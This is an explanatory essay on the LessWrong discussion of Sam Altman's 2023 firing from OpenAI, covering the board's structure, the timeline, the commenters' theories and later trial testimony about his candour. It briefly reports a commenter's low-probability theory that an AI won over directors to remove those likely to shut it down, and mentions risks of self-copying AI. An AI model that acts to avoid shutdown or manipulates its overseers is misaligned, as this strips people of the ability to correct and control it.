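# The LessWrong thread on Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI, November 2023

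## The firing and how the thread followed it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The only reason it gave publicly was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within five days Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

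LessWrong is a forum used by many people who worry about the risks of advanced AI. About 15 minutes after the board announced the firing, someone posted a link to the announcement there under the title "Sam Altman fired from OpenAI". Over the next few days, readers shared news, theories and odds in the comments. They were informed outsiders trying to work out, mostly from tweets and press leaks, what had happened inside a company whose own staff did not know.

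### Why four directors were enough

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The research needed far more money than donors would give, so the nonprofit later added subsidiaries that could take investment.

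By 2023 the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled a for-profit company that controlled OpenAI Global, LLC. OpenAI Global was a "capped-profit" company, meaning its investors could earn returns only up to a limit. Employees and investors owned most of it through a holding company. Microsoft, which had put in $10 billion in cash and computing credits, owned a minority stake.

That money did not come with a vote on the board. The directors described the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" in their 17 November announcement, quoted in the technology blog Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023). Their duty was to the mission, and OpenAI had warned investors that it had no obligation ever to make a profit. The directors were also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover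 any system that met the definition.

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left, and nobody had replaced them.

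The empty seats reduced the number of votes needed to remove a director. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without a formal meeting. That took five votes on a board of nine but only four on a board of six. Sutskever and the three outsiders had those four votes, and they did not have to warn Altman or Brockman.

### 17 to 22 November

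On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. Altman joined the video call and found the whole board there except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman, who learned on a second call that he would lose his board seat but keep his job as president. The public announcement appeared at about the same time. Microsoft got roughly a minute's notice. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had known since the night before because the directors had chosen her as interim chief executive. Other employees found out when the public did, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman fired as CEO of OpenAI*.

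Daring Fireball called the board's statement "absolutely scathing" by corporate standards. Brockman quit within hours. Three senior researchers then resigned: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Mądry, who led the team preparing for catastrophic risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor.

On Saturday 18 November Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from "malfeasance". The same day The Verge reported that the directors were discussing Altman's return, which Microsoft and other investors wanted.

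Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November for talks mediated by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Murati hoped to rehire them both, but the directors were looking for a different chief executive. Two technology executives reportedly turned the job down, and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, refused to discuss a deal that might have merged the two firms. That night the board gave the job to Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff, all four directors stood by their decision and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency". A few hours later Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

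On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. About 500 of some 700 employees had signed by an early count, and 745 of 770, or 97 per cent, by a later one. The signers complained that the directors had produced no written evidence for their charge, and quoted them as having told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

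The letter is strong evidence that the employees had more leverage than the board. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had just hired Altman, and the board, despite its formal control of OpenAI, could not run it without engineers. The letter is much weaker evidence about Altman's candour. The signers said they had not seen the board's case, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale, at a valuation of $86 billion, that the firing had put at risk.

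Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, though press accounts generally date his reinstatement to the 22nd. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became its chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation of his conduct.

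### A short post and a running list

Chan (2023) introduced the link in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* with the words "Basically just the title". Lawrence Chan, who posts as LawrenceC, researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had worked at METR and Redwood Research, two well-known organisations in that field. LessWrong (2023) lists the post at 20:42 UTC (12:42 p.m. in San Francisco), with 192 points from readers' votes and 75 comments. The discussion was moderate in size, at about 4,000 words including the post. The post also appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research, where it is filed under *Drama*, a tag for scandals.

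Chan pasted in the central passages of the announcement and, in two rounds of edits, added Brockman's removal as chairman, the names of the four remaining directors, Altman's farewell tweet and Brockman's resignation. After that, most of the news came through the comments. One commenter kept a running list of updates, most only a few words long. It starts with Brockman's exit and a joint statement by Brockman and Altman, which gives the times of the text messages and video calls. Later entries include the three resignations, a rumour that Altman would start something new, another that he might return, and the single word "Tigris", the name of Altman's plan to raise money for an AI chip business. The list then covers the talks at headquarters, Shear's appointment and "lots more resignations (according to an insider)".

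The list's last two entries are the new team at Microsoft and "total chaos". It doesn't include Altman's return, so a reader who relied on it alone would have thought he had left OpenAI for Microsoft.

The comments also included a live prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price can be read as its probability. LessWrong could embed the market in a comment with working buttons, and one reader was pleased to point out that it wasn't a screenshot.

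### What commenters trusted

Many readers first wanted to know what sort of people the four directors were. One commenter asked whether anyone had collected their public statements on existential risk from AI, the danger that it could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. One reply was "A bit, not shareable." Another commenter pasted five of D'Angelo's posts on X from August to October 2023. D'Angelo wrote in one that AGI would "probably" be the most important event in the history of the world, and in another recommended an article on the unintended consequences of pausing AI research. Other commenters noted that Toner worked on AI safety, McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement, and Sutskever co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

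One commenter then noted that D'Angelo had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This seemed to offer a clue to the board's motives, but others briefly replied that Sutskever, Murati and Altman had signed it too. Brockman had not, which one commenter thought was deliberate. The statement could not explain the split, because its signatories included Altman, two of the board members who removed him (D'Angelo and Sutskever), and Murati, who temporarily replaced him.

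The thread depended almost entirely on journalists and their unnamed sources for news of events inside OpenAI. One commenter copied a long press account of Friday's staff meeting, where employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a coup. Sutskever disagreed with the word and said that the board had done its duty to the mission, but conceded "a not ideal element" in the way it had acted. Another commenter pasted tweets by the technology reporter Kara Swisher, whose sources put Sutskever at the centre of the affair. When The Verge reported that the board was talking to Altman about coming back, a commenter observed that the sources seemed to be Altman's supporters and that nothing similar had come from the board's side. Commenters in the same discussion soon saw Altman's own tweet from OpenAI's offices and accepted that somebody had at least invited him in.

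A commenter also called Mądry's resignation notable, because the team Mądry led was responsible for preventing dangers such as AI systems that copy themselves. Someone replied that Mądry had only just started.

An anonymous Reddit post was harder to assess. Its writer claimed to be "close to the situation" and to feel compelled to share more about Altman and the company. One LessWrong commenter looked up the account's other comments and came away sceptical, writing that "The tone is wrong." Another thought the text read like propaganda whether or not the writer worked at OpenAI. Tone is weak evidence, but without a name readers had little else to go on. Larks (2023), in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, shared the same announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum 25 minutes after Chan. Minh Nguyen posted the Reddit text on that forum, where it received 52 points, though those votes may only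 mean that readers wanted others to see it.

Commenters disagreed about whether staff gossip was reliable and whether it should be posted. One reported that OpenAI insiders were angry, and that reviews of the company mentioned poor communication and possibly a toxic workplace. Another wanted better evidence of what employees at large thought, since a few anonymous sources might be allies of the people who had lost out, and suggested sending such material privately to LessWrong's moderators instead. The first commenter was puzzled, because the information was already public, and when asked for a source linked to a discussion of Altman's reputation among OpenAI researchers on Blind, a site where employees talk anonymously about their employers. The staff letter on the Monday largely answered the question of what employees thought. Despite the complaints on Blind, nearly all of them were prepared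 to sign for Altman's return.

Commenters disagreed about what the surprise at Altman's firing showed. One had assumed that alignment researchers were closely connected to OpenAI, and wondered whether their shock meant that very little information passed between the two. A researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, was also shocked but claimed no special access. The best reply was that almost everyone at OpenAI was just as surprised, so the shock wasn't evidence about how closely the company and LessWrong were connected.

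That reply is correct about the firing itself. Apart from the four directors who 
made the decision, only Murati seems to have known beforehand, so even people with good contacts could easily have heard nothing. The complaints behind the firing are a better test of people's contacts. Senior employees had taken concerns about Altman to the board that autumn, and no one in the thread mentions them. This is some evidence for the original worry, although people who had heard about the concerns may have preferred not to discuss them on a public forum.

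### Where the discussion went next

By Monday, people were also discussing the firing in other posts. LessWrong (2023) lists separate posts on Shear's appointment, the Microsoft team, the staff letter, Altman's return and how to typeset Mądry's surname. The post on Altman's return drew only three comments. Much of the discussion had moved to posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long digests of AI news. Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend", posted on 20 November, has 165 comments, more than twice as many as Chan's post, and the sequel two days later, "OpenAI: The Battle of the Board", has 83. A dialogue on whether the firing and its aftermath had reduced existential risk has 84. The move to other posts probably explains why the running list stopped where it did.

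"Facts from a Weekend" also stayed active much longer. In its comments, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern kept posting excerpts from new press reports, beginning with an account of Altman's quarrel with Toner and continuing through December 2023, the end of the internal investigation in March 2024, and Murati's resignation that September. These comments are far more useful than the thread for anything that came out after the first weekend. They need to be read with some care because Gwern was also arguing for a particular explanation, a struggle for control of the board, and chose and framed the excerpts to fit it.

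On the Effective Altruism Forum, people worried more about their own movement, which aims to do good using evidence and reasoning. One of the first commenters on the post by Larks pointed out that two of the four directors had ties to it. Some participants feared a backlash in Silicon Valley. One compared the affair to the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, whom a jury had convicted of fraud weeks earlier. Others answered that it was much too soon to say the board had behaved irresponsibly. New reports repeatedly proved people wrong. One participant called the reports of talks between Altman and the board relatively credible, withdrew the remark as further reporting came in, and then had to retract a second claim, about Shear. After another user complained about claims that kept having to be retracted, the participant announced a break from the discussion.

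John Salter (2023) opened a second thread there on 20 November, *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, to discuss the staff letter. By 2 December the discussion had turned to the lessons of the episode. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on both forums, thought that effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with Altman by giving him money and credibility without good reason to trust him, then firing him without warning or a hearing. A commenter who wrote mainly on LessWrong replied that effective altruists had been in a weak position from the start, and that people were wrong to think a more competent board could easily have removed Altman.

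## What Altman was thought to have hidden from the board

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour without saying what about. Commenters on LessWrong suggested a secret financial interest, securities fraud, an alarming test result, his sister's allegations against him and, least seriously, an AI defending itself. Several of the people who removed Altman have since explained why, first in interviews and later under oath. They describe a long run of smaller incidents rather than one big secret, and they say Altman misled them or his own executives each time.

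### Toner's account

Helen Toner gave the first detailed public explanation of the firing in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright.

Toner gave ChatGPT as one example, saying the directors learned of its launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She repeated this under oath in 2026 and added that it hadn't surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage of the trial. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release that nobody had discussed with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Elon Musk's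 company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's. It is less clear that the episode shows dishonesty. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" and didn't expect it to attract so much attention, so Altman may simply not have thought it worth raising with the board.

Toner's second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests outside investors' money in young AI companies. Altman legally owned the fund. Toner said he had not told the board this, even though he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI answered that this was a quick way to set up the fund and that Altman had no personal stake in its profits. He gave up control in March 2024. Even if OpenAI is right about the profits, the directors had good reason to want to know about his ownership, because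 it was their job to judge conflicts of interest.

She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Keach Hagey reported a possible instance in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that an internal safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

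Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chairman, responded to Toner by citing an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors did not cause the firing. This is some evidence against a safety scandal, but it doesn't address her complaints about ChatGPT and the fund.

### Sutskever's memo

Much of the later evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit Musk filed against OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. Thousands of pages of evidence became public in January 2026, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley (Heath 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The case went to trial in Oakland that April.

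Ilya Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025, and a LessWrong user posted long extracts as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He testified that he had been discussing Altman with the three outside directors when one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo and sent it to the three as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman, who he thought would "find a way" to make the discussions disappear. He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman.

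On the first page Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the examples that followed concerned office politics. Altman had told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. When Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to take over all of its research and have Brockman fired, Altman had neither accepted nor rejected his conditions. Sutskever also described "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave Altman critical feedback, and passed on a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour.

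These complaints are about how Altman treated his executives, but the board's public accusation was about what he told the directors. Toner's examples fit the wording of the announcement much better, though the memo may well have convinced the directors that they couldn't trust him.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, focused on where Sutskever had got his information. He thought most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The Y Combinator story also came from her. Murati had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but Sutskever never checked it with him. He also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, or to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. Asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know if anyone had. Looking back,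 he thought an inexperienced board had rushed the process, and he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

These admissions seriously weaken the memo as evidence of particular incidents, though they matter less for the Pachocki episode, which Sutskever had experienced himself. He also had little reason to exaggerate by the time he testified. He believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and at the trial he valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He still confirmed in court that he had written the memo, including the accusation of lying.

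The New Yorker published its own investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in April 2026. They had material compiled by several OpenAI employees, including Sutskever and Amodei, and called it "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. If he wrote his notes before he left, such complaints were almost three years old when the board fired Altman.

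### The safety review

One section of Sutskever's memo was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". "Mira" is Murati, "Jason" is Kwon, and the DSB is the deployment safety board, OpenAI's internal body for reviewing new models before release. The dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, 11 days before the firing.

In recorded testimony played in court on 6 May 2026, Murati herself said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Peters, 2026; Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

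This is the most specific claim of dishonesty about safety that anyone has made under oath. Altman was speaking to Murati, so her testimony is much better evidence than Sutskever's memo, but the two are not independent because Sutskever heard the story from her. Kwon's account would be the best check. Hagey reported that Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who had not given the advice Altman described. Altman could still have misunderstood something a lawyer told him.

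Eddy asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review and whether Altman had supported or opposed that. Sutskever said he didn't know, though at the time he had thought he did, from secondhand information. The testimony therefore supports a complaint that Altman misreported legal advice, but it does not establish that OpenAI released a dangerous product.

Murati was also concerned more broadly about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", the Khaleej Times reported. Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him. Her testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a rival AI company, but it would be hard to dismiss it as an attempt to justify the firing, which she wasn't defending.

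### What Altman said in court

Toner told the court in video testimony that the directors had talked about "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". The pattern involved Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Tasha McCauley said that people at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's lying, which produced "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" (Lopatto, 2026, in The Verge's live coverage).

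Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Molo also cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy.

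Testifying about the firing, Altman said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations and called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal", according to Wang.

Altman's answer is mainly about intent. He could have left the directors badly informed about ChatGPT or the startup fund without meaning to deceive them. Murati's claim is harder to explain this way because she says he told her something specific and untrue.

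### Guesses about money

One commenter's short list of "typical speculations" in the thread included undisclosed financial interests in "AGI, Worldcoin, or YC". Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project that Altman co-founded, and YC is Y Combinator.

The commenter's suggestion has held up fairly well. Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but at the trial, according to Bloomberg, he confirmed that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator. The commenter had named that connection, though it isn't clear that the directors were unaware of it. The startup fund fits the general idea better, since Toner says that Altman concealed his ownership of it from the board, but the commenter hadn't listed it. Toner also presented the fund as one example among several, not as the reason for the firing.

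Another commenter thought the board's language sounded like directors protecting themselves against securities fraud by Altman. Asked what kind of fraud, the commenter cited Money Stuff, Matt Levine's finance newsletter, for the idea that almost anything bad a public company does can count as securities fraud, because people bought its shares without knowing about it. The main objection was that OpenAI had issued no public securities, so an ordinary fraud claim would be much easier. Another reply pointed out that Microsoft, which is publicly traded, had lost about $40 billion in market value within 15 minutes of the news.

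The objection is weaker than it looks, because American law against securities fraud also covers shares in private companies, and OpenAI's investors and employees held valuable stakes. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. So the question was reasonable. But the fall in Microsoft's share price shows only that investors disliked the firing, and neither Toner nor Sutskever has given fraud against investors as a reason for it. Lightcap had also told staff within a day of the firing that there was no "malfeasance", which should have made fraud seem less likely even then.

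### Guesses about a dangerous AI

One commenter made the more worrying suggestion that Altman had seen a concerning test result and hidden it from the board and the government. The commenter thought this would break President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. But the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose its reporting rules on AI companies, so those rules were not yet in force.

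No director has described such a result. The closest thing in the evidence is the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review at all. Another commenter offered a "wild (probably wrong) theory" that the announcement of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can adapt, had pushed the board to act. The commenter feared that bad actors might use them to get around the model's safety training. OpenAI had announced custom GPTs at the same event as GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo was the one that later featured in the testimony about Altman's honesty.

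The idea of a frightening discovery became much more popular after 22 November, when Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The report linked the discovery to Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project whose model could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters' sources described the letter as one item on a longer list of grievances. The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in its decision.

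The later evidence favours The Verge's source. Toner did not give Q* as a reason in her 2024 account, and it does not appear in the reported testimony about why the directors acted. By early December 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was already treating people who believed Q* still mattered as behind on the news. The research was real and important, but that is not evidence of what the directors were thinking. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. In September of that year, the company released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

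The most extreme guess was that an AI had won over some of the directors and got them to remove the colleagues most likely to shut it down. The author gave this a low probability and seems to have offered it mainly to show that switching off an advanced AI might be harder than people assume. There is no evidence for the theory, and it conflicts with the fact that Toner and Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman, were probably more willing than he was to stop a dangerous system.

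### His sister's allegations

Some commenters wondered if Altman was fired over his sister Annie's public accusation that he had abused her. The person who raised the possibility hoped it was untrue. Someone replied that a board would surely use different language for a firing over sexual misconduct, and the first commenter agreed that this explanation was very unlikely. Another suggested that the allegations could still have led to the firing if the directors had asked Altman about them and caught him being less than candid.

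A month earlier, a LessWrong post had discussed allegations made by Altman's sister. One commenter wondered if somebody had used the forum for "a character-assassination campaign", so that fewer people would defend Altman in a takeover. The commenter offered no evidence beyond the timing, and Altman's sister had been making her accusations online since 2021.

Altman denies the allegations. When his sister sued him in January 2025, he issued a joint statement with his mother and brothers calling her claims "utterly untrue". The reasons that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever reportedly gave for the firing do not include the allegations. The objection about the board's wording was a good one.

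### One secret or many complaints

Most of these guesses assumed that the directors had discovered one hidden fact. This was natural, since boards don't usually dismiss a famous chief executive without warning over accumulated grievances, and a sudden scandal would have explained the hurry. Sutskever's deposition suggests another reason for the secrecy: he expected Altman to stop the discussions if he found out about them.

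In their announcement, the directors wrote that Altman was "not *consistently* candid" and that they had reached this conclusion through a "deliberative review process". Both phrases fit repeated conduct better than a single lie, though a board concealing one serious incident might also have chosen vague language. Commenters paid surprisingly little attention to either phrase.

The commenter who cited staff reviews complaining of poor communication and a possibly toxic workplace came closest. The complaint was about how the company worked day to day, so it didn't depend on a dramatic revelation, and it resembles what Murati and McCauley later said under oath. According to an excerpt in the comments on *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, Time reported in December 2023 that the directors had expected executives to respond differently to the firing because senior leaders had complained to the board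 about Altman.

Still, it was partly a lucky guess. Employees complain about communication at many companies, and few of those companies fire their chief executive. Nothing in the reviews suggested that Altman had misled the directors. The commenter also thought that Sutskever's faction could have found a better way to negotiate with Altman's, so even this explanation was partly about a struggle between them.

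## Whether the fight was about safety, money or power

The leading explanation in the thread was that OpenAI had a cautious nonprofit side and a commercial side, and that the nonprofit side had removed Altman because he was pushing out products too fast. This explanation did not depend on a hidden scandal.

### Why commenters thought it was about safety

Much of this came from a long excerpt that a commenter pasted from a story by The Information, a technology news site. According to the story, the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Some employees still had those arguments in mind when they questioned Sutskever about a coup at Friday's all-hands meeting.

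The Information wrote that some employees took the question about a coup at the meeting to imply that Sutskever might have felt Altman was moving too fast, but Sutskever did not say this in the passages commenters quoted. The link between commercial speed and the firing therefore came partly from staff who had only just heard the news. Sutskever's defence that the board had done its duty to the mission also does little to establish why it fired Altman, because the directors had that duty whatever their reason for acting.

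Commenters also relied on the reporter Kara Swisher. Her sources told her that Altman's pursuit of profit and the speed of development conflicted with the more cautious nonprofit side, and she called OpenAI's developer day on 6 November a moment when Altman was "pushing too far, too fast". But she also tweeted that Sutskever had been in growing conflict with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence", which sounds more like office politics. Commenters saw both accounts but said little about the difference.

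Some commenters liked the idea of a board that would slow things down. One argued that people who speed up AI should expect to lose their companies soon afterwards, so that only those who really thought it would benefit the world would do it. Another disapproved of Altman's tour of some 22 countries and wanted a chief executive who stayed in the office and worked on safety. A third admired Sutskever's thinking about safety but disliked the manner of the firing, because safety work should not feel like a "last minute emergency". These comments are about whether a firing over safety would have been a good idea, so they aren't evidence that safety was the board's motive.

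The directors' choices don't fit well with the theory that they wanted to stop OpenAI selling products. D'Angelo had written enthusiastically in October about helping small AI research groups reach a large audience and earn the revenue to train bigger models. The board's first choice to replace Altman was Murati, whom it praised as the leader of OpenAI's research, product and safety work. Directors who opposed selling products would have been unlikely to pick the executive in charge of them. Emmett Shear, their later choice, was known for worrying about AI risk, but he wrote that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

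### The custom GPT theory

One commenter blamed the firing on custom GPTs, fearing that bad actors would use them to get around safety training, but seems to have misunderstood the product. A custom GPT adds instructions, files and connections to other services but does not retrain the underlying model. OpenAI had let customers retrain an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, since August 2023, so a director with this worry had a better reason to object three months earlier.

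*My current speculation as to what is happening at OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggested that GPTs and other products were using up processors promised to the Superalignment team, which Sutskever co-led and which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The shortage was probably real. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, and about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that the company never came close to providing it. Sutskever could well have resented that, but no director has publicly given the shortage as a reason for the firing.

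The timing is a problem for both versions. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so a product announced 11 days before the firing can't have given him the idea. It could still have made him or the others more impatient.

### Shear's denial and the WilmerHale review

Shear said he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job. He wrote on X that the directors "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Some commenters on Mowshowitz's weekend digest on LessWrong thought he had chosen the word "specific" carefully to leave room for a general disagreement. That is possible, but Shear added that the board's reasoning was "completely different from that", which is hard to reconcile with their interpretation. Lightcap had also ruled out OpenAI's safety practices as the cause in his message to staff that Saturday.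 Both men were trying to calm a company in crisis, and Shear knew only what the directors had told him.

The law firm WilmerHale had much more evidence, from dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI (2023) put its two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, in charge of the inquiry, and they chose the firm after interviewing several others. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers attributed the firing to a "loss of trust" between the board and Altman. They ruled out the pace of development as a cause, as well as the safety and financial concerns that Taylor later mentioned in his reply to Toner. This contradicts the most popular explanation in the thread.

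OpenAI had just reinstated Altman, but its summary partly supported the old board. WilmerHale found that the November announcement had accurately described the directors' decision and reasons, and that the directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers concluded that the directors had the authority to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

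Outsiders can't check any of this because, as OODAloop noted, OpenAI released only the summary, not the lawyers' report. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too removed from the inquiry to judge it. Gwern's complaint at the time that the lawyers had looked only at the firing was a little unfair, since they also considered management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board.

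A bigger weakness is that OpenAI did not explain why the directors had stopped trusting Altman. Even if they had stopped because he gave them wrong information about safety reviews, WilmerHale could still have described the cause of the firing as a loss of trust.

### The directors' worry about oversight

Tasha McCauley's testimony suggests that something like this happened. The jury in Musk v. Altman saw parts of her recorded deposition on 7 May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. That structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, but she said that by 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour.

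McCauley also spoke of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". The reporter added the words in brackets, but they fit the context. She worried that OpenAI would soon be making more consequential decisions and that the directors would not know enough to supervise them. She was not describing a dangerous product.

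Altman's reported misstatement about the three GPT-4 features gave the directors at least one concrete reason for this worry. A joint safety committee with Microsoft reviewed the features, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Hagey's book about OpenAI. A director could think all three features were harmless and still be alarmed at being given wrong information about them.

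David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at the trial. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model was safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and it was not his role to say whether the assumption was true, but his point about a board's duties is still sensible.

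So WilmerHale and McCauley can both be right. The directors may have had no objection to any particular product or to the pace of development, and still have fired Altman partly because they couldn't oversee safety through someone they didn't trust. Fortune (2025) noted that the usual explanation of the firing had shifted from AI safety towards senior executives' doubts about Altman's suitability. That is broadly correct, although McCauley's testimony suggests that the directors thought the two were connected.

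### The struggle for control

The main rival explanation was a fight between factions. The commenter who cited the staff reviews took this view, but also thought that factions in most organisations manage to cooperate and that a coup like this one was unprecedented.

Sutskever's deposition is the best evidence for this view. He said he had wanted the board to fire Altman, and agreed that he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". This happened after several directors left in quick succession. He objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible before then. At the trial he said he had also discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

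Sutskever also had personal reasons to be unhappy. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that he had threatened to quit after OpenAI promoted Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who had worked under him. In his memo, Sutskever named Pachocki as one of the colleagues Altman had allegedly set against each other. This supports Swisher's tweet about "role and influence". But Sutskever saw his complaints about management as connected to the mission. He told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

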